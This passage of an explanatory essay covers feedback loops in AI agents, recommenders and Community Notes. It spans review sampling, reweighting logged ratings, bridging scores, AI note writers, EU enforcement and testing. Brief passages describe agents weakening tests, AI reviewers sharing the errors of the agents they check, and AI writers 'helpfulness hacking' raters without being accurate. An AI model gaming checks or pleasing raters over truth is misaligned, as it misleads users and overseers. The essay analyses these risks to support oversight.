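A pause keeps the error from changing while people wait for up-to-date information. It works best when stopping is safe, but Mirsky and colleagues point out that an agent's actions may already be under way. Stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database, for example, could leave both databases unusable. Pauses also have to start in time, so a program usually has to start them, using a trigger that someone chose in advance. A less sensitive trigger would interrupt less useful work, but it might never activate, as happened with the market-wide circuit breakers in 2010.

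If people can't review every change promptly, they can review a random sample. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a day and people can check 200 of them. If the agents start making the same mistake in a tenth of their changes, the first 30 changes checked have a 96% chance of including it. Reviewers would then learn of the problem within hours, rather than after working through a long backlog. But a day's sample has only a 20% chance of including any one disastrous change, so reviewers should always check changes that could do serious harm.

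Developers already seem to decide which changes to review based on risk. Among projects in *3100 Opinions* that merge some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Leaving test changes unreviewed may be a mistake if an agent weakens a test that would have caught later errors. Randomly checking changes that seem safe would help reveal such misjudgements.

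AI reviewers can check everything quickly, and may do better than a tired person who approves changes without reading them. But they may make the same errors as the agents they check, especially if both use the same model. Suppose agents make 100 errors and each reviewer catches 80% of those it can recognise. If two reviewers can recognise every error and miss errors independently, 20 remain after the first review and 4 after the second. But if 40 of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both reviewers share with the agents, 52 remain after the first review and about 42 after the second. More reviewers of the same kind would never bring the number below 40. People could estimate how many of these shared errors get through by checking a random sample of the changes AI reviewers have approved.

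## Designs that change the loop

Pauses and limits contain an error after the loop has produced it. A developer can also redesign the loop by changing the data the system learns from, the objective it optimises or the control users have over it.

### Correcting the data

A recommender's log over-represents the items the recommender showed. Random exploration and a larger pool of items spread exposure more widely, but exploration also gives users some poor recommendations. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) instead proposes changing how much each logged rating counts in training.

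Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first affects the second. They unroll the loop over time so that the arrows never run in a circle:

recommendations(1) → ratings(1) → estimated tastes(1) → recommendations(2) → ratings(2) → …

Nothing in the graph affects the user's true tastes, which affect her ratings in every round. Past ratings can influence a new recommendation only through the latest estimate of her tastes. The platform has this estimate and its own rule for choosing items, so it can calculate the probability p of each recommendation it made. It then weights each rating by 1/p. Items enter the log in proportion to p, so the weights cancel p out.

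Suppose a platform has two sports videos and describes a viewer's taste for sport with a single number. She would rate the cycling video 5 and the football video 2, an average of 3.5. After some early clicks, the platform recommends cycling 90% of the time. Its next 100 ratings are 90 fives and 10 twos, which average 4.7. The correction divides each rating's weight by the probability that the platform recommended that video, so each cycling rating counts 1/0.9, or 1.11, and each football rating counts 1/0.1, or 10. Both videos then have a total weight of 100, and the average is 3.5 again. The uncorrected estimate would rise further as cycling's share grew, but the expected corrected estimate is 3.5 whatever the share.

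The correction makes the estimate noisier, because ten football ratings now carry half the weight. By a standard formula, the 100 weighted ratings are about as informative as 36 equally weighted ones. If the platform recommended cycling 99% of the time, they would be about as informative as 4. If it never recommended football, there would be no football ratings to reweight. Krauth and colleagues extend the method to a common version of this problem, where a platform never recommends the same item twice to one person. For rounds when an item could not be recommended, they use ratings from rounds when it could.

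The tests used only simulated users. With 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the method lowered the average squared error of predicted ratings from 2.001 to 1.818, compared with 1.896 for the best rival correction. In a simulation based on real film ratings, it also reduced the overlap between different users' recommendations. In another simulation it increased the overlap, so removing the bias in a log doesn't guarantee more variety. Training on randomly chosen items also increased the overlap there, which suggests that feedback was not the cause.

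The method corrects for bias in the log, but it also assumes that recommendations don't change people's true tastes. Suppose the viewer would originally have rated cycling 3, and now rates it 5 only because she has seen so much of it. As new ratings come in, the corrected estimate approaches 3.5, the correct average for her current tastes, although her original tastes average 2.5. Krauth and colleagues suggest a version in which tastes vary over time, but it would track such a change without showing whether the recommendations had caused it.

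### Ranking by agreement

A platform can change the objective by rewarding content that people who usually disagree find useful. Researchers call this bridging. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if its score passes a threshold.

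Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the scoring model:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the generosity of rater u, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, f_n is the note's slant, and i_n is the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. It attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint and slant, so a note gets a high score only if its appeal doesn't depend on the rater's viewpoint.

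Suppose that μ is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and 80% of them have a viewpoint of −1 while the rest have +1.

| Note | Rating from the −1 side | Rating from the +1 side | Plain average | Slant f_n | Score i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bridging | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 |

A plain average would favour the partisan note because its supporters outnumber its opponents. The model gives the bridging note three times the partisan note's score, so a writer gains little by pleasing only the larger side.

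The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero, which matters most for notes with few ratings. A note needs about 10 ratings before X will show it, and most are never judged helpful or unhelpful. Once shown, notes seem to slow the spread of misleading posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Slaughter and colleagues that found a 46% drop in reposts.

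Agreement is still a proxy for accuracy, because both sides can share a mistake and a correct note that one side dislikes may never appear. Raters can also manipulate the scores, which *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) examines with simulated raters.

### AI writers and human raters

Li, De and colleagues proposed letting AI systems write notes while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025, and outside developers can now run their own. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, explain that programs first check 50 trial notes from each AI writer for working links, abuse, and whether they address the post's claims without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to publish notes for people to rate.

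Human verdicts then determine how many notes each AI writer can publish. The limit depends on the writer's hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its recent notes, excluding undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. This feedback is damping because a writer that starts adding notes where people don't want them loses part of its quota.

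The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which also learns from the ratings. X trained one of its models on what raters had found helpful. Other models predict which posts are worth a note and whether raters will approve a draft. After Community Writer submits a note, a program checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

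Three independent studies compare how often AI and human notes earn helpful status. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the think tank R Street Institute, covers all notes over seven months. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compares notes from the researchers' own AI writer with human notes on the same posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for AI-only and human-only notes as a baseline for notes that people and AI write together.

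| Study | Period | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The results differ partly because AI writers don't choose from the same posts as people. Li and Bakker's AI writer could respond to a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts where both people and the AI wrote notes, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note received 22, and having fewer ratings lowered the AI's scores.

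On a scale from 0 to 1, individual ratings of the AI's notes were about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. Such a lopsided gain raises a bridging score less than an equal gain on both sides would.

AI has sped up writing notes more than judging them. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, on posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note, the Community Writer's surviving note came first 60% of the time. But R Street Institute found that, among notes that got a verdict, AI and human notes waited about equally long, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours.

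Coverage has grown too. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% in the year after the first AI writer joined. Of the posts with a helpful note in June, people had proposed no note on 42% and AI writers had proposed none on 30%, so each group covered posts that the other missed.

### Swamping the raters, or pleasing them

If raters supply 10,000 ratings a day and each note needs at least 10 for a verdict, at most 1,000 notes a day can get one, no matter how many notes AI systems write. So far, AI writers have used fewer ratings per helpful note than human writers. R Street Institute counted 304 for AI writers and 908 for humans. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 52% of helpful notes with 22% of the ratings.

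Part of that saving comes from skipping posts and deleting notes early, and mistakes in these decisions may go undetected. In the largest feed of candidate posts, the filter dropped about a quarter of the posts on which people wrote helpful notes. If nobody else writes a note on a skipped post, it looks in the training data like a post that needed no note. This resembles the bias that Krauth and colleagues try to correct. Writing notes on a small random sample of skipped posts would reveal some of these mistakes.

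Asking raters to do more can backfire. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and then revises using people's ratings and suggestions. De and colleagues found that revision improved the notes on average, though not steadily. But only 1.8% reached "helpful" status, perhaps partly because each revision counts as a new note and has to collect ratings again. The median note had five raters, and only 41% of those who rated a first version rated the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from earlier versions. Still, 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other notes, so the feature may reach posts that would otherwise have none.

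AI writers may also learn to please raters without being accurate. Li, De and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking", and it becomes more likely as AI gets better at assembling plausible evidence for false claims. Miller and colleagues measure the Community Writer's success by the same kind of ratings it learns from. OpenAI did the same with thumbs-up ratings before the GPT-4o update. Independent checks of a random sample of notes would help distinguish accurate notes from merely appealing ones.

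Training on a bridging score could also make notes bland and similar. Li, De and colleagues suggest predicting how different types of rater would respond, calculating the bridging score from those predictions, and adding a reward for new styles or approaches. Shared faults are more serious when a few contributors write many of the notes. Indicator, a news site, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

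People might stop writing notes if AI writes most of them. There is little sign of this in the R Street Institute data, where people kept writing roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. Indicator reports that the contributor community shrank in 2025, but AI wrote few notes for most of that year, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Giving users more say

Platforms can also ask users what they want. For example, a platform can survey some users about whether videos were worth their time, train a model to predict the answers, and use the predictions in the ranking. How much this changes the ranking depends on the weight given to the predictions. Suppose a platform scores each video by the number of seconds a viewer is predicted to watch, plus w times the predicted chance that she would call it worth her time. A weight-loss video is predicted to get 60 seconds and a 20% chance, and a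 cookery video 40 seconds and an 80% chance. The cookery video ranks first only if w is above about 33. With w at 10, the platform could truthfully claim to use stated preferences, even though they didn't change the order of these two videos.

Surveys are also limited because the people who answer may differ from those who don't, and because stated preferences can be one-sided. Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by stated preferences mainly removed those from the other political side.

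A "not interested" button can fail for the same reason as a low w, or because it changes what the feed shows today without changing where the loop settles. If the platform keeps learning from viewing time, a few weight-loss videos watched on impulse may bring the topic back, just as the first section's viewer drifted back to 2 hours after one day at 1 hour. A lasting block that viewing time can't override would move the fixed point.

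The European Commission made a similar complaint about TikTok in November 2026. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports the Commission's preliminary finding that the "For You" feed puts viewing time ahead of users' requests to see less of something. The Commission suggested that TikTok give more weight to explicit preferences, stop using viewing time, make controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). TikTok rejects the findings and says users already have direct control, Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports. Dropping viewing time would remove one proxy for what users want, but people also like and share things on impulse.

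The findings are based on the Digital Services Act, an EU law that places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess systemic risks, including those from their recommenders, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

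A feed without profiling might show posts in date order or give everyone the same popular videos. Either would break the feedback loop through the user's profile, but popular videos could still become more popular because the feed shows them. A date-ordered feed can also still reflect the old ranking, which may have influenced which accounts the user follows. The law doesn't require platforms to make a feed without profiling the default, so it helps only people who find and choose it.

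Enforcement has only begun to reach recommenders. In December 2025, X received the first fine under the Act, €120 million, over its paid verification marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). Outsiders need access to data to study feedback loops. In May 2026, the shopping platform Temu received a €200 million fine for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products (Mondaq, *European Commission Fines AliExpress €550million, Emphasising E-commerce Platforms' Responsibilities To Consumers*).

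AliExpress's fine in July, the largest until then, partly concerned a recommender. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* explains that AliExpress had overlooked how its recommender and advertising systems promoted illegal products. It also hadn't realistically compared the number of its moderators with their workload, and it relied on a single measure that didn't track whether illegal products appeared or came back. The Commission's own tests found many illegal products that AliExpress had recommended or advertised before removing them, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). AliExpress had until 20 October to submit a plan of remedies and appeared to be planning an appeal.

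None of these three fines concerned the option without profiling. The TikTok case examines how a feed learns in the most detail, but its findings are still preliminary. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### What to measure before release

Regular tests of a recommender should measure more than its accuracy on last month's log, because the recommender may have influenced the behaviour it predicts. Before a full release, a developer could run the loop with a small share of users and measure its gain. Suppose the developer raises the share of cycling content in some randomly chosen users' feeds by 10 percentage points for a week, then retrains the recommender and stops adjusting the feeds. If those feeds then contain 4 points more cycling content than a control group's, the gain is about 0.4.

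The developer should also check later rounds, because a delay can make a deviation return after it seems to have gone. A small test misses much of the feedback between users, as the earlier experiments on feeds did. Mehta and colleagues had only logs from deployed chatbots, and no platform seems to have published a randomised measurement of its recommender's gain.

To measure drift, the developer needs a holdout group, a random set of users whose feeds don't learn from their behaviour. Suppose cycling rises from 10% to 18% of clicks in the holdout group, perhaps because the Tour de France is on, and from 10% to 30% among other users. The loop then accounts for about 12 points of the other users' 20-point rise.

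Krauth and colleagues define the effect of feedback more narrowly. They compare a recommender trained on reactions to its own recommendations with one trained on a "shadow" log of reactions to random recommendations. Both personalise their recommendations, so the comparison separates the effect of feedback from that of personalisation. The comparison is easy to run in a simulation, but on a real platform some users would have to receive the random recommendations. The Facebook, Instagram and X experiments that switched ranking on or off come close to a holdout test, but they measure the effect of ranking as a whole, not of retraining alone.

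Tests of gain and drift can miss a loop with several resting points, like that of the news reader who could end up firmly in favour or mildly opposed. A developer can look for such loops by running several copies of the system, each learning only from its own randomly assigned users. Large differences between the copies would reveal such a loop even if each copy looks stable. The Music Lab's worlds worked this way, but on a site built for the experiment. On a commercial platform, each copy would have less data to learn from, and friends in different copies would influence each other, hiding some of the differences.

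A developer also needs to know whether people want the result. It could record what users want from the feed at the start, ask them months later whether they are glad of how their habits and interests have changed, and ask the holdout group the same questions. Like Bob with his conspiracy videos, users may approve of a change only because it has happened, so a large gap between what they first wanted and what they later approve of is a reason to investigate. The survey should include people who have left. If 90% of the 700 users who stay endorse the change, but only 20% of the 300 who leave do, overall endorsement is 69%, not 90%. Asking users whether they endorse how a feed has changed them would go further than the surveys that Milli, Stray and their colleagues ran on real platforms.
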